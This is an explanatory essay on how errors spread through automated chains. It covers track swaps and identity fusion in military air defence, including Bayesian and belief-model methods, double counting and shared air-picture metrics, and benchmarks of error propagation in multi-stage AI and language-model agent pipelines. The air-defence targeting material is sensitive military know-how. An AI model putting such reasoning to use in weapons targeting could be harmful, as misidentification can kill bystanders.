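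In a hypothetical case, objects A, B and C are in a line at 0, 2 and 4 kilometres. The radar tracks B and C. The missile's sensor tracks A and B but places both 2 kilometres too far along the line, so its track of A coincides with the radar's track of B, and its track of B with the radar's track of C. Global assignment pairs these tracks because they fit perfectly, but both pairings are wrong. If the radar had identified C as the warhead, the missile would home in on B. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a correct match unless the sensors are aligned.

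Alignment can itself depend on track correlation. To measure the offset between two sensors, the software compares their reports on the same objects, so it must first match those reports. It can start with isolated aircraft, whose reports it is very unlikely to mismatch.

### A correct identity on the wrong aircraft

In the air base example, suppose an air picture manager has used the flight schedule to label the transport friendly, and the bomber has been correctly identified as hostile from other evidence. Then the two aircraft pass close to each other and their tracks swap, so the bomber is now labeled friendly and the transport hostile.

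Both identifications were correct when people and software made them. Both tracks show accurate positions and speeds, and the air picture still contains one friend and one hostile. The swap happened because each aircraft's reports fitted the other's track, so there may be no visible jump.

After the swap, software that ranks only hostile and unknown tracks, as in Roux and van Vuuren's design, receives the transport's track but not the bomber's. Even though every later stage works as designed, the operator sees the transport displayed as a hostile aircraft on a threatening course, with a feasible shot.

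As a rough example, suppose that one aircraft is friendly and the other hostile, that each label was 99 percent certain before they passed each other, and that there was a 10 percent chance of a swap. A label is now correct if it was right and there was no swap, or if it was wrong and a swap fixed it. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 89 percent. If the system still shows 99 percent, or just the word "hostile", its users have no way of knowing that the certainty has fallen. Raising the original certainty from 99 to 100 percent would raise the final figure only to 90 percent.

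Exposing the swap requires new evidence about the aircraft itself. A visual sighting would be enough, and a change in behaviour might be, such as a supposed transport accelerating beyond a transport's top speed. Another IFF interrogation would not help, because the transport's silence would seem to confirm the wrong label. Nor would re-examining the old evidence, which was sound but concerned the other aircraft.

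Software could record when two tracks came close enough to swap and lower its confidence in both identities, or prompt someone to identify the aircraft again. That would take time and leave more aircraft labeled unknown in crowded airspace, but the label would at least pass the uncertainty on to the next stage.

### Sharing measurements or finished tracks

When several ships or batteries defend the same area, each sees it with its own radars. On an ordinary military data link, they send each other finished tracks, and each receiver has to decide which of these match its own. If the sender has already swapped two tracks, the receiver gets two smooth tracks with the wrong identities and doesn't have the individual radar reports it would need to undo the swap.

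The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability works differently. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which conceived it, describes the design in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). Once a ship has at least a tentative track on an object, it sends all the other ships its unsmoothed radar measurements of the object's distance, bearing, elevation and, if available, speed towards or away from the radar. It also shares replies to IFF. Every ship then runs the same calculations on the same data to build its own copy of a composite track that gives more weight to more accurate sensors.

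If one ship's radar loses an aircraft behind a mountain, the system continues the track using measurements from other ships. A ship working alone would have to extrapolate the track, and the growing error would make a wrong association more likely when the aircraft reappeared. The system also continually aligns the sensors with each other and gives each track the same number on every ship. People and computers use that number to look up information about an aircraft. Confusion over track numbers contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

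Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005), in *Detection Systems Information Fusion*, also from the laboratory, write that delays and limited bandwidth make the ships' pictures differ slightly, but much less than separately built pictures would. They add that the system keeps hold of tracks through manoeuvres and crowded airspace that would hopelessly confuse a single sensor. It can also join the pieces of a track after a gap in the data, which is especially useful if somebody identified the aircraft before the gap. But joining the pieces is also an association, and a mistaken one would transfer the identity to another aircraft.

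In tests off the US east coast in 1994, five ships built identical pictures in dense air traffic, with jamming in some scenarios. Later that year, ships fired missiles at drones using radar data from other ships, and the missiles came within lethal range in almost all cases. This is good evidence that the ships' network could deliver precise data quickly. But the 1995 account comes from the developers, and it doesn't report how often tracks were attached to the wrong object or identities were lost.

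Sharing everything also spreads mistakes. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* notes that a rate of false tracks that a single ship can tolerate is often too high for a network. If five ships each create two false tracks an hour and share them all, every crew sees ten an hour. The designers therefore added processing to remove false tracks. Swaps are harder to remove because the tracks belong to real aircraft. When ships keep separate pictures, one may show a friend where another shows an enemy, and the disagreement alerts the crews. If every ship makes the same calculation from the same measurements, all of them may show the same wrong identity.

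The system is still in use. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes versions for Navy ships, E-2 radar aircraft and Marine Corps units in its report for fiscal year 2024.

### Grading a shared air picture

*Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (SIAP System Engineering Task Force, 2003) lists the US military's eight standard measures for judging a shared air picture. The last column of the table shows how a single swap between a friend and an enemy would affect each measure in an otherwise perfect picture of 100 aircraft.

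| Measure | Perfect when | After one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every object has a track | Still perfect |
| Clarity | There are no duplicate tracks and no tracks without an object | Still perfect |
| Continuity | An object's track number never changes | Two aircraft change numbers |
| Kinematic accuracy | Tracks match the objects' positions and velocities | Still perfect |
| Identification completeness | Every tracked object has an identity | Still perfect |
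| Identification correctness | Every tracked object has the correct identity | Falls to 98% |
| Identification clarity | No tracked object has an ambiguous identity | Still perfect |
| Commonality | All participants have the same number, position and identity for each track | Still perfect if all of them have the swap |

Only the continuity and identification correctness scores reflect the swap, and a score of 98 percent may look good. The two errors are also more serious than the average suggests, because they put a friendly aircraft on the target list and take an enemy aircraft off it.

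The way testers calculate scores can also hide mistakes. According to *Track-to-truth metrics*, part of the documentation for the Stone Soup tracking library, the library's identification measures use the last identity recorded for each track. A track that was labelled hostile for ten minutes and corrected just before it ended would therefore count as correctly identified throughout.

Most of the measures require testers to know what was in the sky. In a live exercise with ordinary airliners nearby, they may not be able to tell whether a track that matches no known object is false or belongs to a passing aircraft. When testers don't know what was there, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing the participants' pictures with each other, or checking whether each picture is consistent over time. Comparing pictures can reveal a swap that appears in only some of them, but not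 one that appears in all of them.

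## How combining evidence can produce false confidence

Even if every report is roughly correct, merging them can cause a system to assign more confidence to a conclusion than the evidence justifies. This can happen when two reports rest on the same observation, or when the object belongs to a class the software wasn't designed to recognize.

### Bayesian identity fusion

Military systems that follow NATO's technical standard *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) use Bayes' rule to combine evidence of identity. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a prototype for a German air-defence control centre, based on an early draft of the standard. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes later Airbus Defence and Space systems for ships and ground forces.

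The software first converts each source's output into likelihoods, the probabilities of getting that output from each class of object. For each class, it multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources together, then multiplies the result by the class's expected share of the traffic. Finally, it scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose an airliner approaches the air base. It doesn't answer the military IFF question, because airliners don't carry the coded equipment, and a radar that recognises aircraft types reports a large jet. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

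| | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of traffic | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood of no IFF reply | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of "large jet" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| Probability | 9% | 79% | 12% |

If the designers had left neutral aircraft off the list, the same evidence would give a 56 percent probability that the airliner is hostile, because the probabilities of the two remaining classes would have to add up to 100 percent. Bodenmüller therefore requires the list to cover every possibility, and his example list of aircraft types ends with "other air target", though someone still has to estimate what the sensors would report for such a target.

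The software then recommends the label with the lowest expected loss, based on a table of the losses that each wrong label would cause. Bodenmüller's system uses different tables for different situations, such as peace and rising tension, so the same evidence can lead to different labels.

### Counting one report twice

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the sources are independent within each class, the same condition that applies to filters in series. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 1,000, and a lookout's report has a likelihood ratio of 10. The report raises the odds to 1 to 100, or about 1 percent. But it reaches the missile battery twice, once by radio and once forwarded by a headquarters over a data link. If the software treats the two copies as separate observations, it multiplies by 10 again, which raises the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. A third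 copy would raise the probability to 50 percent, even though all three copies describe the same sighting by one person.

Bodenmüller's system alerts the operator when sources conflict, such as when one makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely. These alerts can't reveal double counting, because copies of the same report never conflict.

Bodenmüller points out that data links such as Link 16 pass on final identities without showing what they were based on. If two ships both report an aircraft as hostile, a receiver can't tell whether each ship saw it or both are repeating the same report. Bodenmüller, like Stroscher and Schneider, prefers to exchange likelihoods rather than final identities. To recognise repeated reports, the receiver would also need to know which observation each likelihood came from.

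Exchanging likelihoods also avoids counting the base rate twice. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 1,000 before two stations observe it independently, and each observation has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of hostile. The combined odds should be 10 to 1, a 91 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile. If each station first applies the base rate and reports odds of 1 to 10, and the receiver multiplies these, it gets 1 to 100, or about 1 percent. The system would classify a probable attacker as almost certainly harmless. In the draft standard, stations exchange likelihoods before applying the base rate, and the receiver applies it once.

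An inflated probability does no harm if it doesn't change the decision. In Mindrup's simulations, a fusion method that assumes independence remained accurate even when the two classifiers' evidence was strongly correlated. But he tested only whether the method chose the right label. A later stage that used the inflated probability to rank threats could still put them in the wrong order, and the inflation grows with each extra copy of the same evidence.

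### Position errors that two trackers share

Fusing two position estimates raises the same problem. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck list three reasons why trackers' errors may be related: they used the same measurements, they started from the same information, or they share uncertainty about how the object moves. The third can apply even when each tracker has its own radar. If the transport turns, both trackers at first predict that it will fly straight, so both estimates err towards the same side.

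Suppose two estimates each have a standard deviation of 100 metres. If their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 71 metres. If their errors are identical, the average is no better than either estimate, but software that assumes independence will still report 71 metres. The gate will then be too small, and the next report may fall outside it. Saha (1994) wrote in *Effect of cross-correlation on track-to-track fusion* that evaluations of track fusion often ignored this dependence because including it complicated the calculation.

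Covariance intersection is a method for fusing estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are related. For a position along a line, the usual formula for independent estimates adds their precisions, which are the inverses of their variances (squared standard deviations):

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and P is the variance of the result. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions:

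1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The software usually chooses the weight ω, which is between 0 and 1, to make the resulting error as small as possible. For the two estimates above, the formula gives an error of 100 metres at any weight, so the second estimate adds nothing. According to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, the method never understates the actual error, however the inputs' errors are related. This holds only if neither input understates its own error.

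In two dimensions, covariance intersection can still gain a lot from a second estimate. Suppose one radar has an error of 10 metres north–south and 100 metres east–west, and another radar, at a right angle to the first, has the reverse. If the software assumes the errors are independent, it calculates a combined error of 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives the same position but an error of 14 metres in both directions. If the errors really are independent, the larger figure makes the gate twice the area it needs to be, which lets in more reports from neighbouring aircraft.

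Designers can partly avoid this drawback by having the trackers record how their errors are related, as Radtke and colleagues propose, but the trackers then have to send each other more data.

### Representing ignorance and conflict

Bayesian software has to divide probability among particular classes even if the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. If it has no evidence about an object and gives equal probability to nine types of aircraft and one type of missile, it starts with a 90 percent probability that the object is an aircraft, only because the list has more types of aircraft.

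Farrell uses an alternative called the transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets published in 1990. The model distributes one unit of support, called mass, and can give mass to a group of classes without dividing it among the members. If a radio signal shows that an aircraft is military but not which kind, the mass goes to the group "military aircraft". With no evidence, all the mass goes to the group that contains every class.

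To combine two reports about the same object, the software multiplies their masses and assigns each product to the classes that both reports allow. If the reports have no class in common, the software records the product as conflict, which Farrell interprets as support for something that isn't on the list. In a well-known example he uses, one doctor thinks a headache is 99 percent likely to be a migraine and 1 percent likely to be a stroke, and another thinks it is 99 percent likely to be an allergy and 1 percent likely to be a stroke. Multiplying the probabilities and scaling them to 100 percent makes a stroke certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. The transferable belief model assigns 0.01 percent to a stroke and the other 99.99 percent to something that neither doctor considered.

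The model has a separate rule for evidence that could belong to either of two objects. Suppose one track is 90 percent likely to be the transport and 10 percent likely to be the bomber, the other track is the reverse, and then they cross. Farrell notes that systems have usually either labelled both tracks "unknown", which discards what was known, or left the labels unchanged, which makes each 50 percent likely to be wrong. His rule gives each track a mass of 0.82 for "transport or bomber" and 0.09 for each aircraft alone. The system can then report a broader label, such as "aircraft", until new evidence arrives. If a new observation of one track favours the bomber at 90 percent, that track is again 90 percent likely to be the bomber.

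A broader label can sometimes replace a list of specific types without losing any information. In a test with 754 possible types, real evidence about an object's speed, altitude and allegiance left 19, which Farrell's software could summarise as two broader categories.

### The case for each method

The result in the headache example depends on each doctor giving the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which weakens the example as an argument against Bayesian methods. If each doctor instead gave that diagnosis 1 percent and lowered their own to 98 percent, the Bayesian result would be about 50 percent migraine, 50 percent allergy and 0.5 percent stroke. Designers of Bayesian systems can therefore avoid absurd certainty by never giving any class a probability of zero.

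The transferable belief model also discards the conflict when it converts masses into probabilities for a decision. Farrell's formula scales up the remaining masses and divides each group's mass equally among its members. In the headache example, this makes a stroke 100 percent certain again. The conflict is useful as a warning only if the software shows it to someone or acts on it before this conversion.

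Conflict can also come from a faulty source or a report assigned to the wrong track, so it doesn't reliably indicate an unlisted type. It can build up even when the sources agree. If five reports each give 0.9 to "bomber" and 0.1 to "fighter", the model assigns 41 percent to conflict. Bayesian fusion of the same reports would make a bomber almost certain, which is correct if the reports are independent.

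The model doesn't prevent double counting either. If a report gives a mass of 0.5 to "hostile" and leaves the rest undecided, counting it twice raises the mass for "hostile" to 0.75.

For crossing tracks, the transferable belief model is useful when nobody can estimate the probability of a swap. If someone can, a Bayesian calculation makes better use of that estimate. With a 20 percent chance of a swap, each original label in the example would be 74 percent likely to be correct, whereas Farrell's rule would give 50 percent whatever the chance of a swap. Bayesian software can also keep the two identities linked, so that identifying one track as the transport identifies the other as the bomber. Farrell recommends this deduction too, although his worked example updates only the observed track. The deduction saves time, but if the new report is assigned to the wrong track, it makes both identities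 wrong.

Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, compared a Bayesian classifier with one based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a close relative of the transferable belief model. Both classified simulated signals from four targets, using either the right or the wrong statistics for those signals. After five signals, the Bayesian classifier was right 70 percent of the time on average, and the Dempster–Shafer classifier 58 percent. But the Bayesian results varied more between cases, with a spread of 36 percentage points against 19. When Peri assigned the masses differently, the two methods did equally well with the right statistics, and the Dempster–Shafer classifier did slightly better with the wrong ones. He describes his data as simplistic, so the test doesn't settle which method would do better in the field.

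There is little public evidence from military use. Bodenmüller writes that his systems' results matched operators' expectations, but that secrecy prevented him from publishing significant results. Matching expectations is weak evidence of accuracy, since operators may make the same mistakes as the software.

The Bayesian approach is better when the sources' error rates are known and the list of classes is complete. The transferable belief model is more attractive when the evidence points only to broad groups, or when nobody can assign probabilities to the tracks the evidence might belong to.

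### Declaring an object "unknown"

Either method can leave an object without a firm identity. In Bodenmüller's loss table, "unknown" is one of the possible labels and has its own losses. Suppose the loss is 100 for labelling a harmless aircraft hostile, 50 for labelling a hostile aircraft harmless, and always 5 for "unknown". "Unknown" is then the best label when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is between 10 and 95 percent, so the airliner in the earlier example, at 12 percent, would be "unknown". If the loss for "unknown" rose to 10, the range would shrink to between 20 and 90 percent, and the software would label the airliner harmless. With a loss above about 33, the software would never use "unknown".

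Mindrup found a similar sensitivity in simulations. The total penalty was lower when the system could decline to declare an identity than when it had to decide every time. For one of his methods, the penalty assigned to not declaring mattered 5 to 10 times as much as any other factor he varied, including the penalties for the two kinds of misidentification.

The consequences of labeling an aircraft "unknown" depend partly on how much time the crew has. If there is time to send a fighter to look, the only loss may be fuel, but if the aircraft could attack within a minute, waiting could get people killed. The label also may not protect a harmless aircraft, since the software may still rank it as a threat.

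### When silence counts as evidence

In Ralston's invented figures, 40 percent of friendly aircraft and 90 percent of hostile ones fail to answer IFF. A hostile aircraft is therefore 2.25 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4). If 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, a silent one has a 20 percent chance of being hostile.

When transponders are more reliable, silence is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If only 5 percent of friendly aircraft and 99 percent of hostile aircraft were silent, the likelihood ratio would be about 20, and a silent aircraft would be 69 percent likely to be hostile. Fewer friendly aircraft would be silent, but each silent one would be in greater danger because it would be more likely to be judged hostile.

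Querying a transponder again may add no evidence, because a broken one will fail to answer each time. If software treated five unanswered queries as independent evidence, it would raise the probability from 20 to 86 percent, based on Ralston's figures.

Two different sources can also be silent for the same reason. Ralston assumes the data network has no identity for 25 percent of friendly and 75 percent of hostile aircraft, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the ratio for IFF gives 6.75. But if every friendly aircraft missing from the network had an electrical fault that also silenced its transponder, 25 percent of friendly aircraft would be silent on both, instead of the 10 percent that independence implies, and the combined ratio would be only 2.7.

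Bodenmüller's system treats missing signals from ships in a similar way. Many ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The software counts "AIS not received" as evidence, but allows for ships that have no transponder or have switched it off. A broadcast doesn't prove a ship's identity, because AIS messages are easy to fake. The software compares them with stored records and alerts the operator if they don't match.

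### How an identity goes stale

Evidence describes an object when it was observed, which may be long before the evidence arrives. In one of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the system at minute 150. The image shows the object on track A, but tracks A and B came so close together at minute 140 that the software could no longer tell them apart.

Farrell's software keeps a compact history of where each track was and when tracks were too close to distinguish. It finds that track A matches the image's location at minute 70, adds the image to the evidence for A, and then updates the identity estimates from that point to the present. Because A and B may have swapped at minute 140, the image changes the estimates for both. Software without this history might attach the image to whichever object is at that location now, or give A an identity that may belong to B.

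An identification can also become less reliable gradually. When the transport and the bomber passed each other in the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of a swap cut the probability that each label was correct from 99 to 89 percent. After five such passes, it would be only 66 percent.

Evidence can go out of date even when it is matched to the right object. A building that an old record correctly listed as a barracks may since have become a school. If the software stores only the time the record arrived, an old observation can look new. Storing the time of the observation would let later stages give older observations less weight, but somebody would still have to estimate how quickly that kind of evidence goes out of date.

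## Tests of automated chains with no person in them

The harm from a wrong track or identity depends on what later stages do with it. Testers can measure this harm by running the chain twice on the same items, once giving each stage the correct results of all earlier stages and once giving it their actual output. The difference between the two final scores is the effect of propagated errors.

Suppose an air-defence chain recommends the right action for 90 percent of aircraft when its last stage receives the true tracks and identities, and for 70 percent when it receives those produced by the earlier stages. Errors from the earlier stages therefore lower the score by 20 percentage points. The last stage's own errors account for the other 10 points, so even perfect tracking and identification would not raise the score above 90 percent.

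### A chain that redesigns optical fibres

*PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) runs this comparison on AI models that recommend improvements to photonic crystal fibres, which are glass fibres that guide light with a pattern of tiny holes or rods. In four successive stages, a single model names the type of fibre from a picture of the cross-section, estimates how much light escapes, diagnoses the cause, and recommends which dimension to change and by how much. The grading rules are based on the physics of each fibre type and agreed with simulations in 94 percent of cases.

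| Model | Best dimension chosen: true inputs | Own inputs | Acceptable change proposed: true inputs | Own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 32.5% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 58.0% | 47.5% | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Lite | 42.0% | 30.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

A change is acceptable if it goes in the right direction and is of a reasonable size. Wrong inputs lowered the models' scores by 10 to 17 percentage points, but most failures would have happened with true inputs too. GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong dimension 67.5 percent of the time with its own inputs and 51.5 percent of the time with true ones. Across the six comparisons, true inputs reduced failures by 17 to 38 percent. None of the three models is close to the best of late 2026, so the scores are dated.

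The benchmark's end-to-end score fell from 0.380 with true inputs to 0.215 when GPT-4o-mini produced its own. This drop may overstate the effect on the final recommendation, because the score counts a success only if the first stage identified the right type of fibre and the last stage chose the right direction. The testers supply the type in the test with true inputs, but when the chain produces its own inputs, it loses credit for every wrong type, even if its final recommendation is right.

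The other published rates imply that GPT-4o-mini chose the right direction about 44 percent of the time on its own inputs. If the true-input run counts every first answer as correct, the model chose the right direction 38 percent of the time in that run, and the drop in the end-to-end score would come entirely from the scoring rule. Neither figure fits the last two columns of the table, which also require the right direction. The end-to-end score is therefore weak evidence of how much damage the propagated errors did.

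Chen and colleagues also report that the last stage failed in 68.5 percent of cases when the first stage had named the wrong type, and in 26.5 percent when it had named the right one. Part of that gap may exist because some fibres are hard for both stages. Running the same fibre twice, once with the true inputs and once with the chain's own, avoids this problem because the fibre is equally difficult both times.

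The last stage of this chain also received the original pictures again, and the testers gave it the amount of light the fibre was losing, so it could detect signs of an error in an earlier answer. An air-defence stage that receives only the label "hostile" cannot do this, so a wrong input might affect it more.

### Failures after a correct first stage

Early errors do not always dominate, even though they affect everything that follows. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, a chain that finds items on dashboards, which are screens that display several charts at once. When the chain is asked for the highest bar in a particular chart, the first stage finds the chart and cuts it out of the image, and the second draws a box around the bar. Each stage counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the right one is more than half of the total area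 the two boxes cover.

The chain failed on 174 of 414 requests, and the first stage was correct in 150 of those failures. In 135 of the 150, the second stage also failed when the testers gave it a perfectly cut-out chart.

The reason is that the first stage was correct on 91 percent of requests, whereas the second was correct on only 61 percent even with perfect inputs. The first stage gave only 38 wrong answers, so its errors could not have caused most of the 174 failures. In the earlier example of contaminated tracks, by contrast, bad inputs caused 8 of the 12.5 percentage points of wrong labels. Each chain has to be tested to find which stage causes the most errors.

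The chain still found the right item in 14 of the 38 cases where the first stage's answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain that a badly placed cut can still include the item, so the second stage can find it without having to correct the first stage's error. But when a track is attached to the wrong aircraft, the right aircraft's data may be missing altogether.

Conversely, in 15 cases the chain failed even though the first stage's cut was good enough to count as correct. The second stage could answer these requests when given a perfect cut. Zhang and colleagues think the imperfect cuts had removed something the second stage needed.

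### What the comparison can hide

The dashboard results also reveal a weakness of comparing true and own inputs. They show how the second stage did on each request with a perfect cut and with the chain's own:

| | Right with the chain's own cut | Wrong with the chain's own cut |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a perfect cut | 222 | 30 |
| Wrong with a perfect cut | 18 | 144 |

The chain answered 252 requests correctly with perfect cuts and 240 with its own, a difference of 3 percentage points. But its own cuts made 30 correct answers wrong and happened to correct 18 others. If the 30 were the dangerous cases, the small net difference would be misleading. Testers can avoid misleading readers by publishing each item's result under both conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

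A single comparison also doesn't show which earlier stage caused the damage, because it replaces the results of all the earlier stages at once. Testers can correct one stage at a time, but the separate improvements may not sum to the improvement from correcting every stage together. For example, if a wrong track and a wrong type would each lead to the same bad recommendation, correcting only one of them doesn't change the recommendation.

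A stage tuned for faulty inputs may also handle true ones poorly. If engineers have tuned a ranking stage to give little weight to tracks from a radar that often reports false ones, it may give true tracks too little weight as well. The score with true inputs is then lower than it could be, and the test understates what better tracking would achieve once the ranking stage is retuned.

A misassociation on one scan can put the gate in the wrong place on the next, so a test that compares single moments would miss the later mistakes. To catch errors that build up over time, the own-input run has to continue long enough for the chain to recover or get worse.

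### Estimating propagation from the timing of errors

Engineers often have records of when each stage failed but no true-input run. Pan and colleagues, whose distinction between primary and propagated errors appeared earlier, built a statistical model for this case. It assumes that a stage makes its own errors at a constant rate, and that each error in the preceding stage temporarily raises that rate:

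error rate at time t = λ₀ + Σ α × β × exp(−β × (t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the stage's own error rate, and the sum covers all earlier errors in the preceding stage, which occur at times tⱼ. Each of these errors triggers α further errors on average, and β determines how quickly the effect fades.

Pan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Two detection modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time. The next stage made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, plus an average of 0.3 for each detection error. Its total was therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 errors per unit of time, of which 19 percent were propagated from the detection modules. With enough data, the method recovered the rates to within a few percent.

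The method can estimate what share of errors came from upstream, but usually not which ones. With β also 0.3, as in these data, one detection error immediately raises the next stage's error rate by 0.09, from 0.5 to 0.59. Even an error at that moment would have only a 15 percent chance of having been caused by the detection error.

They then simulated a car that detects objects with a camera and a laser scanner and locates them. They made the detectors miss objects at rates based on published tests in bad weather, up to 60 percent of the time in fog. After 180 seconds, the model predicted how many location errors would occur in the next 20 seconds. It did about as well as simpler models that ignored the detectors when the weather was constant, and clearly better when snow, rain or fog came and went.

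This is evidence that detection errors help predict location errors, but predicting the total well does not confirm the split between primary and propagated errors. On a real road, fog might impair both stages independently. The model assumes that a stage's own error rate is constant, so it could count the extra location errors as propagated.

### Running such a test in air defence

Each of these tests requires the correct answer at every stage. An air-defence tester could get these answers from a simulation, or from an exercise in which every aircraft records its own position. The tester could then supply the true tracks, types and identities one at a time and record how the recommendations change.

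The percentages from the fibre and dashboard tests would not apply to aircraft. Every dashboard request had an item to find, and every fibre had a recommended change, so neither test measured how often a chain acts when it should do nothing. Acting needlessly is the main danger when nearly all aircraft are harmless. The dashboard test had 414 requests. If 5 tracks in 10,000 are hostile, a random sample of 414 tracks would include a hostile one only about a fifth of the time.

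Testers would have to include many more hostile tracks than normally occur, measure the detection and false alarm rates separately, and calculate precision for the expected base rate. Unlike in the fibre and dashboard cases, an enemy may also try to mislead the software by jamming radars or imitating friendly aircraft, which could cause several stages to fail at once.

### Chains of language-model agents

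Some chains pass text or data between language models, or between successive steps of one model. Chen and colleagues compared 12 ways of arranging such agents on the fibre task. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Arrangement | GPT-4o-mini: acceptable change | Qwen-VL-Max: acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Several agents debate before a judge | 73.1% | 41.1% |
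| Agents repeatedly revise and select proposals | 23.2% | 73.2% |

Debate raised one model's final score and lowered the other's, and repeated revision had the opposite effect on each. Final scores do not show how many errors each arrangement passed on, added or removed, but these results make it risky to assume that an arrangement that suppresses errors with one model will do so with another.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents on long data analyses in *LongDS-Bench*. The 68 tasks averaged 33 requests each. Many requests depended on earlier results, for example by asking the agent to return to an old definition. The best of five models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered 48 percent of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task.

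Later requests depended on more earlier results but were also more complicated in themselves, so propagated errors cannot explain the whole drop. Xu and colleagues used an AI coding agent to sort the failures by cause, and human reviewers largely agreed with its labels. Problems with keeping track of earlier work accounted for 52 to 69 percent of failures, depending on the model. In the largest group of these, the tested agent answered correctly given its earlier results, but those results were wrong.

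Xu and colleagues also cleared the agent's stored variables and results once during each task, but kept the conversation. This slightly improved performance on tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and substantially hurt it where the agent had been doing well. Clearing the stored results may have removed errors in the first case and useful work in the second. But tasks chosen because a first run went badly tend to go better on any second run, so chance could also explain the small improvement.

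### Why coherent errors get through

Suppose the identification stage wrongly labels the transport hostile. Given that label, the later stages correctly rank it as a threat and match a missile to it, as they did after the track swap. A check of whether each stage's output follows from its input would find no errors after the first.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, gives a formal version of this argument for agents that look up documents and reason from them. The formal version applies only to errors that later steps build on consistently, so its conclusion that such errors pass step-by-step checks is true almost by definition. It doesn't show how common these errors are, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest they are common in long data analyses.

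Mishra's remedy compares each step with both the previous step and the documents retrieved at the start. Because the first document may be wrong, the software also uses a summary of three documents. In Mishra's tests, the complete monitoring system caught 89.4 percent of these errors and had a false alarm rate of 5.3 percent. If one run in 100 contained such an error, about 15 percent of the system's alarms would be correct.

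Checks on the form of an output are weaker still. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested a chain in which the model GLM-5.2 makes a decision, audits it, and tries to resolve any problem. The test used 60 cases based on consumer complaints and three damaged versions of each, with evidence that was shortened, incomplete or contradictory. The damage lowered the success rate in all nine comparisons with the undamaged cases. Yet the share of outputs in the required format rose in all nine, although three of the increases could have been due to chance, so a check of the format alone would not have detected the drop in success.

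Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage detected the damage every time, but the last stage never recovered from it. An audit that flagged everything would also detect every damaged case, so this result is impressive only if the audit also passes undamaged ones. The measure of success also relied on the model's own assessment of validity, so some of the measured decline may come from the model correctly labelling the evidence as inadequate. The test used one model and ran once, so it is better evidence that correctly formatted outputs can have faulty content than of how often they do.

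### Weighting errors by their effect on the decision

Ordinary perception tests count every mistake of the same kind equally. Engineers use planner-aware measures for driverless cars, which account for how each mistake affects the planner, the stage that chooses an action. The tester runs the planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then measures how much the plan changes or how much more harm it would cause. Missing a parked vehicle far behind the car probably won't change the plan, but missing a pedestrian ahead may mean the car fails to brake.

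A less accurate aircraft classifier can lead to fewer wrong recommendations. Suppose one classifier makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 tracks and another makes 30. Four of the first classifier's mistakes put a friendly aircraft on the target list, compared with one of the second's. All the other mistakes confuse types of hostile aircraft that call for the same response, so they don't change the recommendation.

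The dashboard test shows why such measures are useful. Its rule for a correct first stage penalised 14 harmless cuts and accepted 15 that apparently did harm. A measure based on the second stage's answer would have scored both groups differently.

In the fibre benchmark, example pictures raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at naming fibre types from 13 to 29 percent, but its rate of acceptable changes stayed at about 80 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that better perception is not enough for better design. The benchmark is weak support for that conclusion, because the question about changes already included the type of fibre, so better recognition had little chance to help.

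A planner-aware score depends on the planner as well as on perception. If the planner ignored pedestrians, failing to detect one would look harmless. A perception error can also improve the plan, if the planner would have chosen badly with true inputs. Some errors matter only later. If perception swaps the identities of a friend and an enemy while both are out of range, the recommendations may not change for several minutes, and a test that ended before then would not count the swap.

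### Training stages together or separately

Engineers can also train the whole chain jointly, using errors in its final decisions to adjust every stage. This training reduces the perception mistakes that matter most to the decision and makes later stages better at handling the mistakes that remain. The stages can pass each other detailed numerical data instead of labels.

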